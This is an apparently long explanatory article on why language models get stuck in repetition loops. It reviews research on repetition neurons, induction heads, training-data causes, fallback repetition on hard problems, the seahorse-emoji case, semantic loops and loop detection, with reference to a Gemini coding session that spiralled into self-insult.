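Attention heads move information between positions. After each attention layer, a feed-forward network processes every position separately, and its units are called neurons. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for neurons involved in loops. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters. For every neuron, they compared the average activation in the 30 tokens before the repetition began with the average in the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons became far more active. In one model, the activation of the top four kept rising as the loop went on, much as the probabilities do.

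The neurons clustered in the middle layers and especially in the last layer. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the middle group detects repetition and the last group produces it. They then generated 100 new looping texts per model and set the neurons to zero from the point where each loop began. This removed up to 25 percent of the loops, or 35 percent with the best settings, so they attribute roughly 30 percent of the problem to these neurons and leave the other 70 percent unexplained.

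They also ran the experiment in reverse, raising the neurons' activation in texts that had not looped, and more of the texts then looped. In one example about kitchen sinks, the model finished its sentence before copying sentences from before the intervention, so the neurons seem to promote copying in general rather than particular words. However, raising the activation of randomly chosen neurons also caused many loops, though fewer, so disturbing a network is apparently enough to make it repeat itself.

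The neurons' relationship to induction heads is less clear. In Gemma-2B the two were concentrated in some of the same layers, but Hiraoka and Inui found no strong match in Pythia or Llama. A follow-up, *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), studied both together. According to the 2026 survey, it found that the neurons are often downstream of induction heads and amplify their signal.

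A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders address this by splitting a network's activity into a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) amplified features one by one in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They called a feature a repetition feature if amplifying it made the output repetitive enough. On questions that ask for lists, amplifying all the repetition features in one layer of Llama raised its repetition score from 0.28 to 0.62, and suppressing them lowered it to 0.19. Amplifying the same number of ordinary features had almost no effect.

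The features that turned up repeatedly involved names, times and mathematics. This weakly supports the content claim, since nothing emotional was needed. But the test questions were factual, so a feature for despair had little chance of appearing.

Newer models still have circuits of this sort, or at least parts that researchers can edit to similar effect. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examines Google's open Gemma 4 models, which loop when asked for long factual lists. Asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right and then answered Volans for all the rest, while still numbering them correctly. When the researchers reversed the effect of one neuron in this model, the loops on their original prompts disappeared. In a 31-billion-parameter model, they had to disable 1,062 neurons. On prompts and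 random seeds they had not used to choose the edits, loops across four models fell from 46 to 12 in 384 outputs.

These neurons are not a "loop circuit", though, because Lazaridis and colleagues found different layers and mostly different neurons when they repeated their search on other looping outputs from the same model. In the smallest model, an edit a few layers before those that contributed most to the repeated token worked better than an edit to those layers themselves, perhaps because it kept the output from entering the loop.

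*Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (2026) studied models that write sequences of amino acids instead of words, and so have no vocabulary for shame or failure. These models also loop, and their repetition was even more diffuse, spread across many neurons instead of concentrated in a few specialised ones.

### Training data or trained network

The explanations so far place the cause of repetition in the trained network, but a rival account places it in the training text. Vera Zúñiga (2026) describes both sides in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*. In 2021, Fu and colleagues blamed "high-inflow" words, which tend to follow many different words. If most word sequences lead to the same few words, a generator will keep returning to them. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 on text sorted by how repetitive it was, and found that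 more repetitive training text led to more repetitive output. When they stopped the model from attending to repeated words during training, it repeated itself less. They argued that repetition in the data underlies both the inflow explanation and the one based on self-reinforcement.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, fit the training-data explanation fairly well. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) notes that looping became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, then returned with reasoning models. Reasoning models are trained on examples full of backtracking and second thoughts, which are cyclic by nature.

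Vera Zúñiga compared 17 existing models without using a prompt or sampling. Each model received two random tokens, produced its most probable next token, and kept repeating this step using only the latest two tokens. Zúñiga ran the test from 96 starting pairs and counted how many paths ended with the model repeating one token forever. In eight of the 17 models, from seven families, at least 30 percent of the paths ended this way, and at least 30 percent ended at the same token.

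The most informative comparison is between Pythia and GPT-Neo, two transformer families trained on the same collection of text, the Pile. In Pythia models, between 37 and 80 percent of paths ended on a self-repeating token, while in GPT-Neo models at most about 5 percent did. Yet paths in the two families often led to the same place. In the GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters, 54 percent of paths led to a line break, more than in a Pythia model of similar size, but none stayed there. This suggests that the training data determine where paths lead and that something about the network determines whether they get stuck.

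Two further tests were less conclusive. Training Pythia on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed changed the result only from 46 to 43 percent. But that version was trained on much of its smaller dataset twice, which put some repetition back. The effect of repeated data is also nonlinear. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues found in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* that it damages a model's predictions most at an intermediate number of repeats. In the second test, the tokens where paths ended had high inflow, but so do common words. Compared with words of similar frequency, these tokens had unusually high inflow in only one of 13 models.

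Vera Zúñiga acknowledges that the census has limits. It compares finished models, so it cannot overturn Li's experiment, which changed the training data and observed the result. Its two-token window is also far shorter than the history of an agent in real use, which can run to thousands of tokens. With a 16-token window, the self-repeating endpoints disappeared in four of the six models tested, and adding just nine tokens of text in front could change a model's category.

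The two accounts are compatible. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* shows that how often pairs of words recur in the training text, and how reliably the second follows the first, strongly affects whether induction heads form. Training on repetitive text produces the copying circuit, which then copies whatever is in the context. But the data account allows the wording of a meltdown to matter more. If despairing people repeat themselves more than calm people do, a model trained on their writing could learn to repeat itself when writing about despair.

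### What copying can explain in a spiral

In the July session, before the loop began, Gemini listed one thing after another that it was a disgrace to, so the context contained "I am a disgrace" several times before those words became a sentence of their own. An induction head would promote those four words after every full stop, but after "disgrace" it would promote "to", which had followed it each time. The first full stop after "disgrace" therefore went against the pattern. Once it appeared, an induction head could copy the shorter sentence, and after a second copy the repetition could sustain itself.

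The list itself is a looser kind of copying, in which the frame stays fixed and the last part changes. Induction heads may be able to do this too. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that met the strict definition of an induction head on random tokens but also matched text by similarity. One linked words to their translations, and another recognised which template a line of made-up text followed. Heads like these could maintain a tone or sentence pattern without repeating exact words, although the examples were hand-picked and none involved emotional text.

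Literal copying can't explain the first self-insult, because it can only promote a token that is already in the context, and a session that starts with a compiler and a "cautiously optimistic" assistant does not contain the phrase "an absolute fool". Copying by similarity might explain part of it. After twenty test reports that end in "failed", a head that matches related words might promote "failure", which could then lead to "I am a failure". Repetition would then help start the spiral, but the shift from reporting a failed test to calling itself a failure must still have another source, most likely pretraining or post-training.

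Researchers could test this with an open model that produces such spirals. They could replace "failed" in the test reports with a neutral code and see whether the first insult comes later or not at all. They could also switch off the strongest induction heads. If copying only sustains a spiral, the first insult should still appear at the usual point, but the verbatim loop should not follow. If the insult disappears too, the claim that copying starts the spiral would be much better supported. However, switching off those heads also makes a model worse at using its own history, so the insult might disappear because the model no longer tracks how often it has failed.

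## Repetition when the model has no workable next step

Copying circuits need something to copy, so they don't explain how repetition starts. It may start because the model is having difficulty. A model has to write something at every step until it produces the end marker, even when nothing it could write would help. Repetition is a common kind of fallback behaviour, which is what a model produces when it has no good continuation. This could explain why meltdowns tend to happen when a task is going badly, even if the model never learned an emotional response to failure.

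### When the answers run out

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues studied fallback behaviour in *From Loops to Oops* (2024) by asking models for more facts than exist. One prompt stated that the Olympic rings have 25 colours, when they have five, and left the model to fill in the numbered list. Most of the experiments used greedy decoding and 95 questions like this one, each with at most 15 correct answers.

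Once the models had run out of facts, some invented new answers, which is usually called hallucination. Others repeated answers they had already given. Patterned text, in which the form of a sentence stays the same and the details change, fell between the two.

Weaker models mostly repeated themselves, while stronger ones made up more facts, whether the extra strength came from more parameters, more pretraining or training to follow instructions. For example, a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters mainly repeated facts after only 2 to 4 billion tokens of pretraining. Later versions of it gave more correct answers but also more false ones. When the questions concerned people who did not exist, Pythia models with under a billion parameters made up about 15 percent of their answers, compared with over 30 percent for larger ones. Random sampling also reduced repetition but increased hallucination,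 so raising the temperature can replace obvious repetition with errors that are harder to notice.

These models are old now, but weaker models still seem to loop more. The 2026 paper *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* tested models on correcting the output of a text-recognition program. Two small open Qwen models repeated a short phrase at least three times in 3.4 and 1.4 percent of their outputs, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. The models ran on different software and at different numerical precision, so the difference in looping may not be due to model strength.

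Ivgi and colleagues found the opposite progression within a single output. As models ran out of plausible answers, even the best ones went from inventing facts to writing patterned text and then to exact repetition. The July session also ended with patterned text, the list of disgraces, followed by exact repetition. But copying circuits alone could produce that order, so the order doesn't show that Gemini had run out of things to try.

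### Harder problems, more loops

Reasoning models provide better evidence that difficulty matters. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues gave nine open models problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. A response counted as looping if the same run of 30 words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times. The test was this strict because looser ones also caught harmless reuse of a formula.

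All nine models looped at low temperatures. The table shows the looping rates for two families under greedy decoding. Most of these models were made by distillation, in which a smaller "student" model trains on text written by a larger "teacher". QwQ-32B is the teacher of the two OpenThinker3 models.

| Model | Parameters | Looping responses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
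| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 4% |

A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more often than its teacher. The smaller OpenThinker3 model looped in 30 percent of its responses, while its teacher looped in 4 percent, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause. Raising the temperature removed most of the looping, but the students still wrote much longer responses than the teacher.

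The researchers also compared the 20 problems on which each model did worst at a temperature of 0.8 with the 20 on which it did best. Under greedy decoding, the smaller OpenThinker3 model looped in 51 percent of its responses to the hard problems and 13 percent of those to the easy ones. Most other models also looped more often on the hard problems.

Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception, and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then got stuck repeating that they would now present it, much like Gemini's "I'll submit" loop. Evidently, a model can lack a good next step when it has finished as well as when it is failing. This may also be relevant to the Cursor case, where Gemini had reportedly fixed the user's lint errors before its rant began.

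### How an easy step overtakes the right one

In Proposition 3.1 of their paper, Pipis and colleagues explain mathematically why a model would repeat itself on a hard problem instead of making a bad attempt at it. Suppose there are $n$ equally common kinds of situation, each with its own right step. In the training text, the writer takes the right step with probability $1-p$ and, with probability $p$, an easy step that is the same in every situation, such as restating the problem.

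Now take a learner that can't tell the situations apart. It must use the same probabilities in all of them: $q_0$ for the easy step and $q_1$ to $q_n$ for the hard ones. Its average loss in training is

$$-p \log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q_i$$

Subject to the probabilities adding up to 1, the loss is smallest when

$$q_0 = p \qquad \text{and} \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

The easy step keeps its full probability, while the hard steps share the rest. With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the easy step has a probability of 0.3 and each hard step has 0.14. The right step appears in the training text more than twice as often as the easy one, but the learner gives the easy step more than twice the probability of any single hard step. Greedy decoding therefore picks the easy step. If that step leads back to the same situation, the decoder keeps picking it indefinitely.

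The easy step is the most likely choice whenever $n$ is greater than $(1-p)/p$, which is 2.33 here, so three indistinguishable options are enough.

Sampling gets the model out of this loop without teaching it anything. At a temperature of 0.2, the learner in this example takes the easy step 90 percent of the time, or about nine times in a row on average before it tries something else. At a temperature of 1, it takes the easy step 30 percent of the time. But the hard steps are as likely as each other at every temperature, so when the learner tries one, it picks the right one only one time in five.

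### A graph with one hard choice

Real models can tell some situations apart, and they can use everything they have written so far. To see whether they loop anyway, Pipis and colleagues trained a transformer with 85 million parameters to find its way through a small graph. A start node leads to a root, and five separate paths lead out from the root. The model is given a shuffled list of the connections and the name of the goal, which lies at the end of one path. There is only one way forward everywhere except at the root, where the model has to work out which path ends at the goal.

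The training examples were walks through such graphs. At each node, the walk moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. A model that had learned these probabilities perfectly would go straight to the goal under greedy decoding.

The trained model often shuttled between the start and the root instead. It reached the goal in only 5.5 percent of tests, compared with 20 percent for picking a path at random. Unlike the learner in the proposition, it sometimes escaped, but many walks reached their token limit first. With shorter paths, which made the choice at the root easier to learn, greedy looping disappeared and the model nearly always reached the goal. The jump back to the start had the same probability in both versions. This is good evidence that difficulty can cause loops, at least in a small model with an easy way to go backwards.

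Temperature helped only to a limited extent, as the proposition suggests. When the training walks also explored wrong paths, the model reached the goal in 72 percent of tests at a temperature of 1, but its walks averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

(The researchers retrained the models in their graph experiments after discovering that a padding error had affected training. Some figures in earlier versions of the paper are therefore different.)

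### Making the same mistake again

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the graph task, the training walks took one of the five paths at random, followed it to the end and returned to the root if it was the wrong one. Each path should therefore have a probability of 0.2 at the root. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, and the errors tended to favor the same paths each time it returned. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable option, so even a small error can decide every choice. With greedy decoding, the model took its most visited path about 12 times on average and found the goal in 44 percent of tests. With sampling, it found the goal in about 99 percent, and its walks were about as long as those in the training data.

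The model's second choice at the root also stayed the same 60 percent of the time from one visit to the next, even though greedy decoding never selects the second choice. Pipis and colleagues conclude that part of the preference was there all along, rather than created by self-reinforcement. Some loops may therefore continue simply because the model faces the same choice with the same bias, which complicates the persistence claim.

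A model may even prefer an option because that option has already failed. The researchers built a graph with ten paths and trained a model on walks that took the right path half the time and each of four wrong paths with probability 0.125. A model that can't tell the ten paths apart can still recognise one it has just tried, and it learns that such a path comes up again with probability 0.125. The remaining 0.875 is spread over the nine other paths, at about 0.097 each, so the failed path becomes the most probable single choice. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation for why their model, under greedy decoding, took the same path about 17 times on average and reached the goal in only 15 percent of tests.

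In the five-path version, slightly biasing the training walks toward paths they had not yet taken stopped the model from revisiting paths under greedy decoding, and it always found the goal.

### Two loops in real mathematics

Pipis and colleagues also examined two responses from the smaller OpenThinker3 model in detail. In one, the task was to group twelve letters into pairs, sort the letters within each pair and calculate a probability. The model counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept rephrasing the statement that each pair is in alphabetical order. Eventually it repeated nearly the same sentence until the output ended.

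The researchers cut the response just before the final loop and had each model continue it five times. The student looped every time and the teacher never did. They then sampled 50 longer continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for a useful insight into the problem. GPT-5 found such an insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's. So the student gave much less probability to the steps that would have helped, as we would expect if the proposition were true.

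In the other response, about numbers divisible by 22, the student made an error that led to a contradiction. It went back, made the same error and reached the same contradiction several more times. It eventually got past this, but fell into another loop while listing sums. The teacher found the mistake immediately in all five greedy continuations when it took over at the first contradiction, but got stuck in all five when it took over at the later loop.

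The late takeover is the more worrying result for coding agents. The teacher could solve the problem, but it got stuck when it continued from a long record of another model's confused attempts. An agent's history is full of its own failed attempts, which might make it get stuck in the same way. This is only one example, though, and the teacher escaped more often when the researchers sampled its continuations.

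### One looping example in a thousand

In the graph experiments so far, the model did not become more certain as it looped. In the version with exploration, the probability of jumping from the root back to the start stayed roughly level. In real reasoning models, by contrast, the probability of the top token rose towards 1 in both mathematics responses once the final loop had begun, as it did in the pasting experiments.

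Pipis and colleagues reproduced this rise by replacing one training walk in a thousand with a walk that only went back and forth between the start and the root. The model trained on this mixture behaved normally at first, but after it had gone back and forth a few times, the probability that it would do so again climbed towards 1.

Bayes' rule shows why so few examples are enough. An ordinary walk goes from the start to the root with probability 0.7 and straight back with probability 0.3, so it completes a lap with probability 0.21, while a looping walk always completes the lap. Each lap therefore multiplies the odds that this is a looping walk by $1/0.21$, or about 4.8. The odds begin at about 1 to 1,000, reach about 2.5 to 1 in favour after five laps, and are more than 50 to 1 after seven.

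The added walks made loops much worse at low temperature. In the version without exploration, at a temperature of 0.2, the average number of returns from the root to the start rose from 6 to 34, and the success rate halved to 10 percent. Loops caused by a slight preference between paths required one looping walk in a hundred, and the overall effect was small.

Pretraining text contains some documents that repeat a line many times, so this is a plausible source of self-reinforcement in real models. The same reasoning might apply to tone. Very few documents consist mostly of self-abuse, but a document that already contains five lines of it is much more likely to be one of them. A model that has learned this would expect more self-abuse to follow, even in different words.

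### The seahorse emoji

A model can repeat itself when the right next step doesn't exist, as several chatbots did when users asked for a seahorse emoji. There is no such emoji, though many people remember one. The chatbots said that it existed, produced the wrong emoji, corrected themselves and tried again. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* traces the first known example to October 2024, but the question only went viral in September 2025.

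The AI researcher Theia Vogel analysed the case in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* According to duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*, Vogel suggested that models may have picked up the false memory from people in their training data, or may have generalised from the many other sea animals that have emojis. Either way, the model starts its answer as if the emoji existed.

The next error occurs at the model's output layer, according to an explanation by Brian Huang quoted in Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025). To write an emoji, a model builds an internal vector that combines the subject with the idea of an emoji, and the output layer compares this vector with those of all the tokens in the vocabulary. For a horse, the match is the horse emoji. For a seahorse there is no match, so the model outputs the nearest token, and the answer contains a fish. Once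 the fish is in the context, it is obviously wrong, and the natural continuation is a correction. In the correction, the model promises the real seahorse emoji, so it again has to produce an emoji that doesn't exist.

This has the same structure as the graph experiments, with the correction as the easy step that leads back to the same choice. The false belief and the missing token are enough to cause the first few rounds without any earlier repetition, and self-reinforcement can only contribute later.

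The responses varied between chatbots. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire* reproduces a GPT-5 response that announced a "FINAL ACTUAL TRUE ANSWER", gave a unicorn and added "stop brain". Claude Sonnet 4 offered a unicorn and a wave, apologised for the confusion and insisted that the emoji existed. Google's AI Mode answered that the emoji didn't exist. Know Your Meme reproduces a screenshot, posted by a user on X, of Gemini in a Discord server calling itself "a prison for emojis" and begging for it to stop. The screenshot doesn't show Gemini's instructions, so a persona may have influenced that response.

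One of these loops, described in heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, ended when ChatGPT suggested combining two existing emojis, so the model did have a way to stop repeating itself. Newer models mostly avoid the problem by getting the first step right. Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* compared six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all six ended up answering no.

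### Self-blame as the easy step

When an assistant can't solve its task, the easy step might be to apologize or insult itself. This is an inference from the work on loops, and nobody has shown it in a meltdown. The two mathematics responses looped by restating facts and sums, and neither contained any self-blame.

Still, self-blame fits the proposition well. The right fix for a failing test depends on the bug, and a model may be unable to tell it from many plausible wrong ones. "I'm sorry, I made a mistake" makes sense after almost any failure. It also leaves the code unchanged, so the model faces the same choice again. An apology could be the most likely single step without being common in training. If apologies followed 5 percent of failures and the model couldn't distinguish between 20 possible fixes, each fix would have a probability of only 4.75 percent. Rerunning the same command could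 work the same way in an agent that loops without distress language.

The July session fits this only partly, because Gemini kept trying to fix the compiler as well as apologising. That looks more like the walks that went down a wrong path, returned to the start and tried again, with Gemini's self-blame as part of each round. The proposition also doesn't explain why the comments became more despondent. It predicts that the model will keep choosing the easy step, and a mild apology is as easy as a severe one.

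The proposition may not apply to a commercial assistant, because it describes a model that imitates text, while post-training also rewards good results. A reward for solving the task could make the model less likely to apologise. Pipis and colleagues argue that such training still resembles imitation, because the model learns from its own best attempts. They found that a Phi-4 model with some additional training of this kind looped about as much as the one without it.

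If the inference is right, the onset claim is wrong as stated, because the spiral starts when the model can't solve a problem and responds to failure the way it learned to in training. The content claim would be partly right, since any easy step could sustain the loop, but training would determine whether that step is a restatement, a cheerful correction or an insult.

Researchers could test this by giving hints to an open model that produces such spirals. They would stop a failing session just before the first self-insult and add a message that narrows twenty possible fixes down to two. In a control version, the message would have the same length and tone but wouldn't help. If the model blames itself because that is easier than finding a workable next step, the useful hint should make self-blame much less likely, even though the history contains just as many failures. The two messages should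 have similar effects if self-blame depends on the number of failures instead. Unsolvable puzzles, which researchers use to provoke distress language, wouldn't work for this test because there is no solution to hint at.

Giving the same hint later in the session would test whether the text already in the context can sustain a spiral that difficulty started. Once the context contains twenty insults, the model might go on insulting itself even after receiving the complete solution.

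## Loops that repeat a thought in new words

The gloomy comments in the July session came before the verbatim loop, so self-reinforcing sentences can't explain them. The degeneration account could still explain them if a model can get stuck on a thought as well as on a string of tokens. Researchers have described these semantic loops in reasoning models, but they are much harder to define and measure than verbatim ones.

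### Repeating, re-checking and listing

A text can return to the same thought and still make progress. Someone who checks a calculation repeats most of it, but may find an error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, therefore define looping by the lack of progress. They count the episodes in which a reasoning model verifies, revises or restarts something. An episode makes progress if it adds a constraint, corrects a step, changes an intermediate conclusion or supplies new evidence, but not if it only rephrases an earlier statement.

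One to five episodes that move the solution forward are "effective reflection". Reflection is "excessive" when there are more than five episodes, they continue after the model has a complete candidate answer, and they add little. Excessive reflection is a semantic loop in the sense used here. In one example, GLM-4.7-Flash had to explain why a bag of chocolate bars and candied apples weighs 1,937 grams. The model soon calculated that the bag weighs 2,600 grams. It then raised the possibilities that there were fewer apples, that the user had copied the numbers wrong and that the 25 bars should have been 75. It stopped on its own after 2,583 tokens and never began repeating a fixed phrase.

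The cut-off of five is a convention, but some cut-off is needed because ordinary re-checking, like looping, rarely achieves much. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared successive answers within the reasoning of eight models. More than 90 percent of the re-checks left the answer unchanged, and mostly under 2 percent corrected a wrong answer. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's checks after its first answer fixed only five failed answers, all by changing the formatting.

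A patterned list is the reverse of a semantic loop, because its wording stays the same while its content changes. When Gemini listed the things it was a disgrace to, each item was new but repeated the same point, so the list is a borderline case.

### Four ways to say "I have failed you"

Most loop detectors look for recurring n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. The detector that Lazaridis and colleagues used on Gemma 4 flags an output if it ends with at least three copies of the same run of 5 to 40 tokens or contains four identical lines in a row, so it misses paraphrases.

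To catch paraphrases, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of two vectors $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

It equals 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The table applies both methods to five invented lines from a failing coding session. The similarity scores are also invented, to show how the method works.

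| Line | Longest run of words shared with an earlier line | Highest similarity to an earlier line |
|---|---|---|
| I have failed you. | – | – |
| You trusted me and I let you down. | 1 word | 0.78 |
| My work here has been a disappointment to you. | 1 word | 0.74 |
| Everything you asked for, I got wrong. | 1 word | 0.71 |
| I have failed you only on the parser; the lexer works. | 4 words | 0.81 |

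The first four lines express one thought, but share nothing longer than "I" or "you". An n-gram detector misses them, and a repetition penalty has almost nothing to penalize. A similarity threshold of 0.7 flags every line after the first, including the fifth, which is the only one that makes progress because it says where the fault is. Raising the threshold to 0.75 gives a worse result, because the third and fourth lines now pass and the fifth is still flagged.

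Thresholds used in practice have the same problem. *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) split reasoning into chunks at blank lines and flagged any chunk with a similarity of at least 0.99 to one of the previous 100. This threshold catches near-copies but would probably miss all the paraphrases in the table. Even so, it flagged between 60 and 88 percent of the chunks that three small reasoning models wrote about graduate-level science questions under greedy decoding, and 18 to 42 percent at a temperature of 0.6.

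With a different embedding model, 0.99 may be an ordinary score, in which case a threshold of 0.99 can't identify a loop. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026), Mistral-7B's answers had a similarity of 99.5 percent to the reference answers but a word-overlap score of only 6 percent. Gemma2-9B's similarity score was within about 0.3 points of Mistral's, although other measures showed large differences between the two.

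In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, Lai (2026) checked similarity scores against human judgment. Four models debated 71 motions, and Lai scored each argument by its highest similarity to any earlier argument in the debate. Annotators then labelled 200 pairs of arguments. The score would rank a pair that people considered repetitive above one that they didn't only 59 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. One reason is that a rebuttal has to restate what it rebuts. The scores were more useful across many pairs, since the highest-scoring pairs contained more genuine repetition. A similarity measure might therefore show that one set of sessions is more repetitive than another, but it is weak evidence that a particular session is looping.

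*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) avoids similarity scores by counting a loop whenever a model keeps resuming from a line of reasoning it has already found to be wrong. In failed attempts at AIME problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 83 percent of cases under greedy decoding and 48 percent under top-p sampling. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the rates were 44 and 28 percent. This definition works well in mathematics but is hard to apply to a meltdown, because the session contains no proof that a statement like "I have failed you" is wrong.

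### LoopBench

The most detailed study of these loops is *Circular Reasoning* by Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026). They built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to make models loop, with 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks require long arithmetic: square roots, long division and Newton's method for finding roots. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, path planning and logical paradoxes. The researchers instruct the model to write out every step.

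Duan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of loop. A numerical loop is a repeated string of digits that totals more than 500 tokens. A statement loop is a sentence or group of sentences that recurs several times. Statement loops are therefore verbatim too, so the rates below don't count paraphrases. The three figures in each cell are for temperatures of 0.1, 0.6 and 1.0.

| Model | Type | Statement loops (%) | Numerical loops (%) |
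|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen, 14 billion | Reasoning | 45 / 37 / 2 | 30 / 19 / 13 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 10 / 10 / 2 | 25 / 19 / 9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Reasoning | 33 / 13 / 9 | 20 / 28 / 39 |
| Qwen3-8B-base | Pretrained only | 3 / 2 / 0.3 | 39 / 21 / 20 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Instruction-trained | 1 / 0 / 2 | 50 / 18 / 18 |

All types of model produced numerical loops, but statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. At a temperature of 0.6, the 12 open reasoning models had statement loops in 4 to 45 percent of their outputs, compared with at most 3 percent for the other open models. At 1.0, statement loops became much rarer, while numerical loops often persisted. The higher temperature may not fully explain this drop, because Duan and colleagues also raised the number of candidate tokens from 5 to 15 to 30. They used a mild repetition penalty throughout.

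Commercial models did better at their default settings. On LoopBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro in thinking mode had numerical loops in 5 percent of its outputs and statement loops in 0.3 percent. It didn't loop on AIME problems or on a sample of graduate-level questions, so those rates are a poor guide to how often it loops in ordinary use.

Some of the problems are also flawed. Duan and colleagues print one sample for each task, and the square-root sample requires 700 decimal digits of the square root of 99,980,001. That root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer ends in 700 zeros and meets the definition of a numerical loop. The path-planning sample has no solution. Every move changes the sum of the coordinates by one, so any path must cross a point where the sum is 3, and all such points are blocked. In the logic sample, sixteen logicians can see the other numbers in their row and know that the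 row adds up to 50. They could all work out their own number immediately, but in the puzzle they fail for 35 rounds.

If many of the other problems are like these, some numerical loops are correct answers, and models write some statement loops when a problem has no correct answer. Those statement loops would fit the evidence that models repeat themselves when they have no workable next step.

### Circling before the words repeat

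Duan and colleagues also looked at what happens inside a model as a statement loop forms, mainly in the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Qwen3-8B. They tracked the entropy of the next-token probabilities, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. When the text began to repeat, entropy suddenly fell to almost zero. The model's internal state at a given word also became nearly identical from one cycle to the next. This is what one would expect from the pasting experiments.

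The stage before the text repeats is more relevant to semantic loops. For each looping output, Duan and colleagues averaged the model's internal activity over each sentence, sorted the sentences into 200 clusters by similarity, and plotted which cluster each sentence belonged to. In the examples they show, the output began to cycle through the same few clusters well before it repeated any text, while the sentences still differed in wording. They conclude that circular meaning comes before repeated text.

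In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal outputs, words such as "Wait" and "But" were most frequent just before repetition began, and they also received the most attention there. Duan and colleagues regard these words as triggers. In their account, the model reaches an impasse, starts a new attempt with "Wait" and ends up where it was. But they did not test whether removing the words stopped the loops, so the impasse could be causing both the words and the loop.

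The model is also very uncertain about what to write at these words, so entropy is high at many points in the circling stage and close to zero in the verbatim loop. But a model can be stuck on a thought even when its next token is uncertain. Suppose it is certain to call itself a failure but has 20 equally likely ways to begin the sentence. Each opening has a probability of only 5 percent, so the token probabilities don't show that the thought is fixed.

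Once the text repeats, the model's attention pattern helps keep the loop going. The model concentrates its attention on the first tokens of the context and roughly the last 128, a pattern Duan and colleagues call V-shaped. When repeated sentences fill those recent tokens, the model attends mostly to its own repetition. This explains why the verbatim loop persists, but not the circling before it, when the recent text still varies.

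The researchers used the circling stage to predict loops. They trained a classifier to tell a model's internal states during loops from those during normal reasoning, and used it to give each new sentence a score $x_i$. They then kept a cumulative sum:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

Here $r$ is the average score in normal output. A single odd sentence has little effect because later normal sentences bring the sum back down, but a run of odd sentences pushes it up. The system raises an alarm when the sum stays above a threshold for several sentences. Across eight models, it caught 64 to 76 percent of statement loops an average of 37 to 51 sentences before they began. It also raised false alarms on 24 to 34 percent of normal outputs.

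Half of the test outputs contained loops, which makes the method's alarms look more reliable than they would be if loops were rarer. If only one output in ten looped, the method would raise 76 correct alarms and 252 false ones per thousand outputs, at the rates measured for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Intervening early had a modest benefit. A 7-billion-parameter model finished its reasoning in 88 percent of cases when the researchers inserted an instruction to conclude at the early warning, and in 80 percent when they waited for the loop.

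### When a loop is only a subject

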